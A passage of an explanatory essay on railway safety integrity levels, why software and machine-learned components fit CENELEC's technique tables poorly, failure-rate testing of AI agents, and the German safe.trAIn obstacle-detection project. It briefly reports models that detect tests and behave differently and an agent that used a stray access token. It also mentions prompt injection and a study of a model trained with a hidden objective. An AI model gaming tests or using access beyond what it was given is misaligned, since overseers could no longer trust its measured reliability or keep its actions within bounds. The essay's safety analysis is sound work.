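Now suppose the chip is fine, but the engineer who prepared the route table forgot that two routes cross. The interlocking will clear both signals whenever a signaller requests both routes. Every computer with the same table will do the same, so checking the interlocking against a second, identical computer would not reveal the error. The supplier cannot use component data to estimate how likely the engineer was to forget. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are of this systematic kind.

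CENELEC therefore leaves systematic failures out of the calculation. EN 50126 says that "only random failures are considered in the evaluation of the TFFR" (quoted in Short, 2019, *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*). A supplier can calculate 10^-9 for the hardware and give no figure for the software. But passengers face the same danger whichever kind of failure wrongly clears the signal. Short, a retired signalling engineer, thinks railways can reasonably expect the total failure rate, random plus systematic, to match the table.

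Short also argues that the two kinds of failure look alike to a signaller, because nobody knows in advance when a chip will fail or when two trains will first need the forgotten pair of routes. Software therefore has a failure rate in service, which people can measure afterwards but cannot calculate beforehand.

According to Bishop, the UK's Health and Safety Executive introduced levels of integrity as an alternative to probabilities, because people thought design faults could not be treated statistically. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, later attached failure rates to the levels. The same label now stands, awkwardly, for both a numerical target and the methods that are supposed to achieve it.

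### How the technique tables work

For software, CENELEC lists techniques in the tables of EN 50716. The tables cover stages of the work such as architecture, coding and testing, and mark each technique for each safety integrity level. A supplier must use a mandatory technique. It may leave out a highly recommended one if it records why and what it did instead. Recommended techniques can form part of a combination of techniques. A supplier may still use a technique that is not recommended, but must justify it in writing. A dash means that CENELEC neither recommends the technique nor advises against it.

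| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and SIL 2 | SIL 3 and SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding standard | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Running tests on each component | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | – | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof that code meets its specification | – | Recommended | Highly recommended |
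| Diverse programming (separately written versions) | – | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Backward recovery (returning to an earlier state after an error) | – | Not recommended | Not recommended |

CENELEC also approves certain combinations of techniques. To check a component at SIL 3 or SIL 4, a supplier can run tests, measure how much of the code the tests exercise, and add either static analysis or formal proof. The assessor must accept an approved combination and only checks whether the engineers applied it correctly. The supplier can propose a different combination but must persuade the assessor that it is good enough.

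Backward recovery is probably unwelcome in signalling because the trains have moved by the time the program returns to its earlier state. A company that uses a database agent relies on something similar when it restores old data. Artificial intelligence and machine learning are also "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards.

The marks for SIL 1 and SIL 2 are the same throughout the tables, as are those for SIL 3 and SIL 4, so the four bands of failure rates correspond to only two sets of software techniques. A SIL 4 function is allowed to fail only a tenth as often as a SIL 3 function, but its programmers work from the same list of techniques.

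### From a rigorous process to a low failure rate

To get from these techniques to a failure rate, a supplier has to assume that:

1. the hazard analysis identified the right functions and set suitable rates for them;
2. the developers applied the prescribed techniques competently;
3. those techniques prevent or remove nearly all dangerous faults;
4. the remaining faults seldom meet the conditions that trigger them;
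5. dangerous failures are therefore rare enough to fall within the band.

Independent engineers can review the hazard analysis, and an assessor can check the developers' work against their records. Careful specification, reviews and testing plausibly remove faults. The weakest step is inferring a particular failure rate from the claim that few faults remain.

Redmill wrote that the choice of techniques for each level rests on value judgements, and that using those techniques does not necessarily achieve the level. He quotes Hamilton and Rees, who warn against concluding that a system is SIL 3 because its developers followed the SIL 3 process. The developers can properly claim that they followed the process and that an assessor confirmed it. This justifies more confidence in the software, but it usually does not show that the software meets the rate required for its level.

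In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) describe a "large inductive gap" between the process used to develop software and its failure rate. They cite John McDermid, who found in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher integrity levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive. Habli and colleagues propose narrowing the gap by arguing explicitly about the product and explaining how each test or proof bears on the particular function.

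Bishop put numbers on the problem. Suppose a program still contains N dangerous faults after T hours of testing under constant conditions, and the developers have fixed every fault as soon as it caused a failure. A fault that causes failures often would probably have shown itself already, and one that hardly ever does so adds little to the failure rate. The worst case lies in between, with a fault that causes a failure about once in T hours. This gives an upper limit on the expected rate of dangerous failures:

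λ ≤ N / (eT), where e ≈ 2.718

Bishop applied the formula to a real program of 200,000 lines, which its developers had written under a SIL 1 process. They had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula gave a worst case of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between failures. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the formula was probably pessimistic, but 3,000 hours is far too short to show SIL 1. The whole system was safe enough because it had other safeguards to prevent a software failure from causing an accident.

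Program size matters too, since the number of faults tends to grow with the amount of code. Bishop calculated that the same process could reach SIL 1 for a program of 10,000 lines, given 10,000 hours of testing. To reach SIL 4 after the same amount of testing, the developers would need to be 99.97% sure that no dangerous fault remained. The technique tables do not adjust for program size.

### Signalling's service record

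The best defence of the levels is that signalling built to them has worked. Short added up the operating time of ETCS equipment on trains and of four families of electronic interlocking, using manufacturers' figures and some cautious assumptions. The total was 710 million equipment hours, and he knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of a SIL 4 signalling system. He counted one accident to avoid an estimate of zero, which gave a rate of 1.4 × 10^-9 accidents per equipment hour.

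A SIL limits dangerous failures, most of which cause no accident. Railways publish very little about unsafe failures of electronic signalling, so Short used trains passing red signals as a proxy. In Britain, about 500 potentially dangerous cases had occurred for every accident. If between 100 and 1,000 unsafe signalling failures likewise occur for every accident, the rate of unsafe failures is 10^-7 to 10^-6 per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band, although the equipment was supposed to be SIL 4.

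Short then allowed for equipment he could not count, such as axle counters and the units that connect an interlocking to its signals and points. With plausible guesses, the estimate fell to about 10^-8, at the edge of SIL 4. He calls this a conjecture that needs more data.

The record is good evidence that railways can build very safe electronic signalling, but weaker evidence that the techniques in the tables are what make it safe. Some of the interlockings predate the European standards, though Short argues that the standards wrote down existing good practice. There is also no comparison group of similar equipment built by less rigorous methods, so much of the safety may come from experienced engineers, simple logic and the safe state. An AI developer who adopted the same techniques could not assume they would produce a similar safety record.

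### Why testing cannot reach the higher levels

A supplier might prefer to skip the argument about techniques and test the finished software until the result speaks for itself. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of running for T hours without one is e^(-λT). This probability is about 5% when λT is 3. After T hours without a failure, the supplier can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

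3 / T

To show a failure rate below 10^-9 per hour, the supplier needs 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Showing a rate below 10^-5, the least demanding limit for SIL 1, takes 300,000 hours, or 34 years. One failure during the test raises the bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T, where T is the number of hours tested. If the supplier then corrects the fault, strictly the count has to start again, because the corrected program is a different one.

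Habli and colleagues cite an estimate by Butler and Finelli that testing for a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour would take a billion hours, or 114,155 years. Butler and Finelli's assumptions differ from those behind the formula, but the test is just as impossible. According to Habli and colleagues, statistical testing before release can generally show rates of 10^-3 to 10^-4 per hour. Every SIL requires a lower rate than that. By the formula, Short's 710 million hours without an accident support, at 95% confidence, an accident rate of about 4.2 × 10^-9 per hour, three times his figure.

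Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the requirements for the most critical software often lie at or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Showing that software meets such a requirement is often harder than writing software that does. Experience with earlier products helps less with software than with hardware, because programs often do something new. A tiny change in input can also completely change the output, so even a thousand correct outputs may be weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

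### Testing many copies of an agent at once

These calculations assume one machine, or at most a few. A developer can run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once and add up their hours:

| Rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | 10,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 30 hours | 18 minutes |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 12.5 days | 3 hours |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 125 days | 30 hours |
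| 10^-8 | 300 million | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 34 years | 125 days |

If an hour of one copy's time costs a dollar, testing for a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour costs $300,000, and testing for 10^-9 costs $3 billion. The database agent needs much less testing. With good backups, the company wanted about 220,000 tasks without a destructive error, which 10,000 copies could finish in an afternoon at 22 tasks each.

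The result is valid only if the test tasks are representative of the real ones. An agent that always confuses tables with similar names can pass 3 billion hours of tests that contain no such tables. If such tables turn up in one real task in 1,000, the agent will destroy data about every five days. Some models can also detect a test and behave differently in it.

The testers must also detect the failures. At the example's workload, 300,000 hours amount to 2.5 million tasks, far too many for people to check, so a program has to compare each database with the correct result. If the program is known to catch 90% of errors, about 11% more testing compensates for the ones it misses. But if it never detects wrong prices, no amount of testing will show how often the agent gets prices wrong.

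The trials must also be independent. The copies can all run the same model, because the company wants to measure that model's failure rate. But if the 220,000 runs use only 2,000 different tasks, in the worst case they provide no more evidence than 2,000 trials. The company could then claim only that the agent errs less than once in about 670 tasks, rather than once in 73,000. Each copy also needs its own database, or one agent could repair another's mistake before the checker detects it.

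Finally, the agent's version has to stay the same throughout the test. A new model, different standing instructions or an extra tool can change how often the agent fails, and the hours recorded before the change then come from a system that is no longer in use. A version may be replaced before a 125-day test of it is finished.

If these conditions hold, testing can provide much more assurance for agents than it could for interlockings, at least up to SIL 1 or SIL 2. A developer would depend less on the disputed inference from development process to failure rate. The practical limit would be the supply of realistic, varied tasks with answers that a program can check.

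Running more copies also increases the total number of failures in service. A million copies that each fail dangerously at a rate of 10^-5 per hour produce ten dangerous failures an hour. At 10^-9 per hour, they still produce one about every six weeks. A company with one agent and a developer with a million in use would reasonably set different targets for the same software.

### Integrity levels and AI safety levels

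AI developers' safety frameworks also use levels. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. Such levels apply to a model, whereas a SIL applies to a function. A model therefore has the same level whether it drafts birthday messages or deletes customer records. A railway engineer would set very different requirements for those two uses, and might set none for the birthday messages.

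A high level also means something different in each scheme. SIL 4 means that people depend heavily on a function and that it must almost never fail, whereas a high capability level is a warning about the harm a model could help someone do.

The closest counterpart to a function with a SIL is a safeguard around the model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. A developer could set a tolerable rate of missed requests and test the filter against it, although attackers would not behave like a random sample. Without such a test, Redmill's objection to the technique tables also applies here, because installing the safeguards prescribed for a level does not show that they work often enough.

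Redmill also objected to suppliers who advertise a "SIL 3 pump", since safety depends on where and how a customer uses the pump. He proposed that suppliers instead describe how rigorously they developed a component, who assessed it and how independent they were, the test results, and how the component has performed in use. A company choosing a model for its database agent could ask the developer for the same information. The company would still have to decide for itself which of the agent's functions matter and how often each can be allowed to fail.

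## Why learned components do not fit integrity levels

A supplier claims a safety integrity level (SIL) for software based on how engineers developed it, and the prescribed methods assume that people wrote it. But nobody writes the most important part of a learned component. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data determine how such a component behaves, rather than instructions as in a classical program.

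One example of a learned component is the neural network in a camera system that has to spot people in front of a driverless train. The network multiplies the brightness of each pixel by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce a score for "person". A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs thousands of labelled pictures through the network and keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. The finished component is a short program that does arithmetic, plus a file of perhaps several million weights.

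### Four challenges that CENELEC calls hard

Table A.3 of EN 50716, on software architecture, lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as neutral at Basic Integrity and "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards. A supplier can still justify using them in writing, and the assessor may accept the justification. But the supplier must also meet every other requirement for the level, and several of these make little sense for a file of weights.

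In Annex C.3 CENELEC describes four challenges as hard, meaning that nobody can yet be confident of solving them, even with techniques now under development:

1. The training data must be accurate, and complete enough that a situation missing from them is unlikely to occur in service.
2. Engineers cannot see or analyse the structure of the trained software, so they do not know how much of it their tests cover.
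3. The network is useful because it handles cases nobody specified, which makes it hard to check that it has learned the right function.
4. A tiny change to a picture can completely change the result, because the network relies on statistical correlations and not on causes.

Only the trained part is difficult to fit to an integrity level. Suppliers can develop the program that does the arithmetic, the training algorithm and the computer's operating software to the required level in the usual way.

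### Complete requirements

CENELEC requires a software specification to be complete, precise and verifiable. Testers then list the inputs, expected outputs and success criteria for each function. This works well for an interlocking because its route table already contains most of this information.

"Detect people on the track" is clear to a human reader but far from complete. It leaves open what to do about a child half hidden by a signal post, a track worker standing safely to one side, or a poster of a person on a platform wall. Engineers could add rules for these cases, but they need machine learning because they cannot write a rule for which patterns of pixels are a person. They can define the task only by example, using training images. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, describes the selection of training data as the replacement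 for a formal specification.

Thomas and Conrad (2025) discuss a partial remedy in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*. Engineers would divide the operational design domain, the specified conditions in which the system is meant to work, into many small pieces, such as an adult standing on straight track in rain at dusk. Each piece would get its own requirement, training pictures and tests. This would make a vague requirement much easier to test, but the engineers would still have to argue that the pieces cover everything important.

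### Tracing code to requirements

An engineer reviewing an interlocking program can identify the lines that keep the points locked and name the requirement behind them. The engineer can also look for lines with no requirement behind them, which may do something nobody asked for. CENELEC makes this tracing mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4. If the supplier cannot trace some part of the software, it must show that the part does not affect safety.

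In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) call the corresponding problem for neural networks the traceability issue. People cannot match individual weight values to the functions they serve. A supplier also cannot argue that the untraceable part is irrelevant to safety, because all of the detection depends on the weights.

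This also makes repairs harder. Engineers normally design safety measures so that they can test each one separately. According to ISO/IEC, training data added to reduce one risk can also affect the measures against other risks. If a supplier adds pictures of people in rain, the retrained network may get worse at finding people in snow.

A supplier might try to treat the weights as configuration data, like the route table that adapts a standard interlocking to a junction. In the aviation equivalent, the applicant must verify all the behaviour that results from the contents of a data file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters and impossible for a large network.

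### Why one test can cover a whole network

At every SIL, a supplier must measure how much of the code its tests exercise. Low coverage suggests that the tests have missed something or that the program contains functions nobody specified. For a neural network, full coverage is almost no evidence that either problem is absent.

Suppose a toy detector calculates

score = 3 × size − 2 × brightness − 1

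and reports a person if the score is above zero. A large dark figure, with size 1 and brightness 0, scores 2, so the detector correctly reports a person. That single test has run the entire formula. A smaller figure in a pale coat, with size 0.6 and brightness 0.9, scores −1, and the detector misses it. The mistake is in the numbers, and coverage measures only lines of code.

The code for a real neural network repeats the same few lines for every neuron, so one image executes nearly all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that a single random input reached 100% code coverage. They call this the coverage issue. It also applies to requirements, because testers cannot show they have covered requirements that exist only in the weights.

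Stricter measures have the opposite problem of requiring too many tests. Many networks set a neuron's output to zero when its sum is negative, so each neuron can take one of two paths. With 300 such neurons, there are up to 2^300 combinations of paths, or about 10^90, which is more than any supplier could test. CENELEC lets suppliers use other coverage measures if they can justify them, and researchers have proposed several for neural networks, but Thomas and Conrad find that none is generally accepted.

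### Analysing the structure

Testing covers only a sample of a program's behaviour, so suppliers also use static analysis, which examines code without running it. It can establish, for example, that a program never reads a variable before giving it a value, whatever the input. A neural network's arithmetic would probably pass such checks easily, but passing them would be no evidence that the network can recognise a person.

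Human reviewers also cannot tell by reading a trained model whether it is accurate and consistent, a problem Dmitriev and colleagues call the verification issue. However, testing the model on data can meet some of the same objectives as review.

CENELEC's claim that trained software cannot be analysed is too strong for small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method for proving properties of neural networks, and applied it to networks of 300 neurons designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. The method does not have to try all 2^300 combinations of active and inactive neurons, because it can rule out large groups of them at once. But the networks' inputs were quantities such as distance and speed, so the researchers could write the required behaviour as inequalities. Nobody can write "a person is on the track" as an inequality over pixels, so a better proof method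 would still need a specification.

### Qualifying the tools

CENELEC divides development tools into three classes. A text editor is in class T1 because its output does not contribute to the finished code. A test tool is in T2 because it can fail to reveal a fault but cannot create one. A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, is in T3 because its faults can end up in the product. A training program also belongs in T3 by this definition, since it produces the model's weights.

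From SIL 1 upwards, a supplier that uses a T3 tool must have evidence that the tool's output matches its specification or that failures in the output are detected. It can validate the tool, show a record of successful use, or compare the output with that of a different tool. The source program defines what a compiler should produce, but nothing equivalent defines what a training program should produce. Two flawless training programs can produce different weights from the same pictures, so a mismatch does not show that either is faulty.

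A perfect tool could still produce a bad network. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors that are inherent in learning: the chosen type of network may not be able to represent the right function, the training data are only a sample of the real world, and the training algorithm may not find the best available solution. None of these is a software bug, so qualifying the tool does not remove them.

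### What the lowest levels leave out

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to approve some learned components under existing aviation rules. They treat the trained network as a set of detailed software requirements, which programmers then turn into code. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, has levels from A, for failures with catastrophic effects, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. At Level D, the objectives for detailed requirements do not apply, so the developer can test the component against ordinary written requirements, provided training has stopped before the component enters service.

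This is useful for minor functions, but it works because Level D does not include the difficult objectives. Basic Integrity is similarly lenient, since CENELEC recommends traceability there but does not require it, and makes no recommendation for or against static analysis. Thomas and Conrad think that careful work on requirements, data and testing could bring a learned component to about Basic Integrity, or perhaps the first level above it. They expect most safety-critical uses to need more, and rely on the surrounding architecture to provide the rest.

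### The draft amendment of 2026

CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716 in April 2026, with comments due by 26 June. It adds guidance on AI and machine learning, including generative AI, and expands Annex C.3, but introduces no new technical requirements. The standards catalogue iTeh lists 25 April 2027 as the forecast publication date for the draft.

According to the Estonian standards body's notice of the draft, the working group did not think it could relax the provisions yet because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields are still at an early stage. The group did want to clarify that Table A.3 is mainly about the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

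A language model can help write interlocking software without becoming part of the interlocking. Its output is ordinary code, which engineers can read, trace to requirements, analyse and test. EN 50716 already lets a supplier check a tool's output with the same steps it would use for manual work. But a tool that becomes part of the working system counts as software and has to meet the software requirements.

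A company could have its database agent write a script for merging duplicate customer records, which an engineer reviews, tries on a copy and then runs. Or it could let the agent change the production database directly, choosing each step as it goes. The first approach gives the company a fixed program to examine, so most of the objections above no longer apply. But it is slower, and a tired engineer may approve a long script without reading it properly.

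### Answers from other standards

Car makers have more detailed guidance than railways. ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles as a companion to ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a 2025 case study on estimating battery charge, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI models and the AI system as a whole, while ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and its conventional parts.

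The newer document also changes where requirements come from. Engineers derive them partly from a definition of the possible inputs and partly from shortcomings they discover in operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). This approach assumes that the first specification will be incomplete, so it is better suited to a car maker that can update its vehicles than to a railway that must get each change approved. A survey, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks but concludes that existing standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of deep neural networks.

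ISO/IEC TR 5469, a cross-industry technical report, sorts AI technology into three classes. In Class I, developers can use existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that fill the gaps. In Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. One component can span several classes. For example, the code library that runs a network may be Class I, while the trained model is Class II or III.

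The report also grades how a system uses the AI. The most demanding case is an AI that makes decisions within a safety function. At Usage Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At Level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two. Existing safety methods are then enough, even for Class III AI.

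This scheme fits the database agent surprisingly well. If the company relies on backups and access controls for safety, an agent that works on the live database is probably at Level C, because each destructive command it attempts tests those protections. An agent confined to a disposable copy is at Level D. The company can therefore greatly reduce its difficulties by confining the agent to a copy, even if it understands the model no better.

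A three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is due to replace the report. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project for Part 1, describes that part as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, whereas TR 5469 only gives information. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 will contain guidance and Part 3 will contain examples. Part 3 was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

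### Grading by measured performance

A supplier could argue that measuring how often a component fails dangerously is enough to claim the corresponding level in the SIL table. The argument has some force, because following the prescribed techniques does not demonstrate a failure rate either, and a measurement is at least direct evidence. ISO/IEC accepts part of this argument. It allows developers who cannot prove that a function is correct to derive an acceptable failure rate from the target for the whole system and choose the size of the test set to match.

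Thomas and Conrad report, for instance, that the German research project safe.trAIn set a target of 1% for the probability that detection fails when needed. If a train encounters a person on the track once in 1,000 hours, missing one in 100 gives a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour, just outside SIL 1. Testing can demonstrate a rate like that, but it becomes impractical at the higher integrity levels.

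The main objection is that a failure rate depends on both the component and its surroundings. A camera tested in Bavaria in summer has no known failure rate in a Norwegian winter. How often an interlocking's software fails also depends on its surroundings, but engineers can list its limited set of inputs.

Errors also tend to be correlated. Suppose the network misses a person in 1% of pictures and takes ten pictures as the train approaches. If the errors were independent, the probability of missing the person in all ten would be 10^-20. But if the errors occur because the network cannot detect the one person in 100 who wears a certain kind of coat, it misses that person in every picture, and the failure rate per person stays at 1% however many pictures the camera takes.

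A measured rate is still useful, and for functions with modest targets it may be the best evidence available. But calling it a SIL would be misleading, because a SIL also depends on the development methods. The supplier should instead publish the rate with the test conditions and an explanation of how it chose the test cases, so that the railway can judge how well the tests match its own line.

### What language-model agents add

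The camera at least has a fixed task, whereas an agent receives part of its specification from the user, after the developer has finished testing. The instruction "Merge duplicate customers" does not specify how to treat two records for Maria Jansen at the same address, which could be one customer entered twice or a mother and daughter, and the engineer who typed it may not have considered the question.

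The agent also acts in sequences, and its tools give it a very large range of possible actions. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a 50-step task without an error about 95% of the time. In practice, the steps are not independent, because one wrong conclusion can mislead the agent for the rest of the task. CENELEC highly recommends fully defined interfaces even at Basic Integrity, at least around the software as a whole, and makes them mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4. The PocketOS agent, which found a stray access token, had an interface that nobody had defined.

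Agents are also easier to attack than cameras. To fool a camera, an attacker usually has to compute a pattern and place it in front of the lens, whereas prompt injection takes only a sentence in a field the agent reads. A measured failure rate offers little assurance against such attacks, because an attacker looks for inputs that cause failures and uses them repeatedly.

Stopping training before release also does less to fix the behaviour of an agent than that of a camera. A language model's weights may stay the same while its behaviour changes with everything it reads during a task, including notes it saved from earlier tasks. Two agents with identical weights can therefore treat the same table differently.

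A language model uses one set of weights for everything it does, and this may be the hardest feature to reconcile with integrity levels. EN 50716 allows functions in one system to have different levels when the parts are well separated, but shared weights do not provide that separation. If the developer retrains the model to write better emails, a company using it has no assurance that it still handles deletions as before.

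The agent is easier to deal with than the camera in one respect, because it acts on the database through commands that a conventional program can inspect before they run. A rule such as "never delete more than 100 rows" is complete, traceable and testable, even though the model that proposes the deletion is not.

### Can interpretability open the model?

Interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. Complete success would matter greatly for certification, because ISO/IEC expects that a model whose behaviour people could fully explain might count as Class I and so come under existing safety standards.

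In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model and tracked how its internal features influenced one another. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

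Another Anthropic experiment from the same month is closer to an assessor's work. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment does not show whether the weights or the data helped more, but it is a good reason for an assessor to ask for both.

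In November 2025 OpenAI researchers described small language models that they had trained with most weights fixed at zero to make them easier to understand. They could isolate the few connections that carried out a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a program with the matching quotation mark. Such models are much less efficient than ordinary ones of similar ability. The following month Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards more practical goals.

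Because of this work, CENELEC's statement that the structure of trained software is not visible now looks dated. Researchers can see some of the structure and have used it to find faults. But static analysis can rule out a class of errors for every possible input, whereas tracing explains how a model handled a particular prompt. ISO/IEC also warns that an explanation taken from the middle layers of a network does not justify a claim of safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate it. For a database agent, interpretability could reveal that the model confuses test and production systems, but it cannot yet rule out that fault.

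## Evidence from machine learning in driverless trains

CENELEC advises against learned components at SIL 1 and above, for the reasons in Annex C.3 of EN 50716. A German consortium nevertheless spent three years trying to build a safety case for a learned system that detects obstacles in front of a driverless regional train. In a second German project, engineers have driven a real train with a system of this kind.

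### Why driverless metros did not need it

Driverless metros have carried passengers for decades without machine learning. They run in tunnels or on fenced tracks, often with doors along the platform edge, so operators can ignore unexpected obstacles. A metro train mainly has to avoid other trains, and the signalling system keeps track of those.

On regional lines, people walk onto the track, and fallen trees and landslides block it. Signalling does not reliably detect these hazards, so the driver has to watch for them. Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, wrote that TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, knew of no system that fully takes over this task. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, explains that trains at the highest grade of automation, GoA 4, have no driving staff on board, though a control centre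 can intervene.

In slides from its safe.trAIn project (2025), the consortium assumes that only machine learning can detect obstacles for driverless trains. That may be too strong, since Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, proposed pairing a neural network with conventional image processing. They expected each method to miss at least 2% of obstacles, so they would not rely on either alone.

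### What safe.trAIn set out to do

Siemens led the 16 partners in the safe.trAIn project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025. According to Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, the aim was a practical way to link machine learning with the railway's approval process. The partners did not intend to produce a finished product or a complete safety case. The safety case only had to make the approach clear, according to *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß from the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility.

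The system had to detect people on the track and objects large enough to endanger the train. Test runs on a working railway are difficult to arrange, so the partners planned to test mostly in simulation. Even so, test data arrived late and the project needed three extra months.

The team reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources, and found too little experience with most of them to say how to apply them at a particular SIL. It therefore kept the ordinary railway safety case from EN 50129 and added material on machine learning. Röhrig concluded that the existing rules apply unchanged to the train's functions as a whole, even when some components are learned.

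### Twenty-two concerns

The added material starts from a list of "AI safety concerns", meaning problems specific to AI that could make a system less safe. The project used 22 of them:

| Area | Concerns | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and documents | Inadequate definition of the operational design domain; poorly planned performance requirements; insufficient documentation; too little transparency for the people involved | Reviews, development records, a user manual |
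| Data | Untrustworthy sources; poor understanding of the data; bias; inaccurate labels; unrepresentative data; poor division into training and test sets; problems with synthetic data | Reviews of sources, measurements of data quality |
| Model | Poor design choices; overfitting or underfitting; lack of explainability; unreliability in corner cases; lack of robustness; uncertainty | Training curves, performance and robustness tests |
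| Hardware and operation | Hardware problems; integration problems; problems with operational data; data drift; concept drift | Tests on the target computer and on test tracks |

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes how to make each concern checkable by an assessor. Engineers first divide the concern into goals for the particular system, then write pass-or-fail requirements for the evidence and decide when in development to collect it.

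Inaccurate labels, for example, can affect the network that finds the track. It learns from pictures in which someone has marked every track pixel. If one person marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track bed, the examples contradict each other. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require staff to pass a test on the labelling rules, and an inspector to review more than x% of the labels. Engineers also train two identical networks, one on accurate labels and one on deliberately damaged labels, and the difference in their performance must stay below a threshold.

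Schnitzer and colleagues leave x and the threshold open because experts have to choose them for each system. That choice is difficult because it may be unknown how much a small loss of accuracy in the track detector affects the safety of the train. So even a requirement with a clear yes-or-no answer can depend on a number that someone chose by judgement.

Schnitzer and colleagues also accept that dealing with all the concerns does not produce an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm. The method therefore has the same gap as CENELEC's technique tables, but it forces the supplier to look for weaknesses that the older tables do not cover.

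### The concerns that stayed open

Zeller and Schnitzer identified methods for addressing 17 of the 22 concerns. They set aside one, concept drift (a change in what the system is supposed to recognise), because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. The project could not show that it had resolved the remaining four.

Pictures of people in front of moving trains are scarce, so developers generate artificial ones, but a detector may do well on these and badly on real ones. Schnitzer and colleagues suggested comparing the detector's performance and the activity of its neurons on the two kinds of picture. Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that had shown convincingly that the problem was absent, and safe.trAIn did not show this either.

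To handle corner cases, the team would have needed a way to find the rare, difficult situations within the operational design domain. It would also have needed a reliable monitor to recognise, during a journey, scenes unlike anything in the training data.

The other two, uncertainty and data drift, were mostly unfinished. The project did not address uncertainty, which would have meant controlling its sources during development and monitoring it in service. Methods exist for detecting data drift, a gradual change in the camera images after the train enters service, but nobody had applied them to this train.

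The failure on synthetic data matters most because other evidence depends on such data. To test robustness, for example, engineers alter real pictures to imitate glare or bad weather. If they cannot show that artificial pictures are a fair substitute for real ones, the robustness results are doubtful too.

### Two trial assessments

TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland each carried out a trial assessment of the safety case. Both reached critical conclusions, even though they were partners in the project and so lacked the independence a real approval requires.

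TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports that the system did not meet its functional requirements, especially the required detection range of 600 m. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a train that needs a kilometre to stop from 160 km/h needs 600 m from about 120 km/h. With a shorter detection range, the train would have to run more slowly or would sometimes be unable to stop in time.

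TÜV NORD also found the evidence less mature than it is for conventional software. It considered the approach suitable in principle, but wanted the developers to apply it more thoroughly and, above all, to prove that their measures worked as well as they claimed. The project had not examined whether the software tools were fit for use, which is a serious omission because faults in training tools are hard to notice.

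Röhrig reports that the team had not justified its acceptance thresholds convincingly, and that it was unclear whether the tests were representative or numerous enough. Some of the evidence consisted of heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the network, and people can interpret these differently. It was also unclear whether combining several detectors made the whole system better. In the first tests, the system did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use. Zeller and Schnitzer counted 17 concerns that had suitable methods, but the results of those methods were less encouraging than that count suggests.

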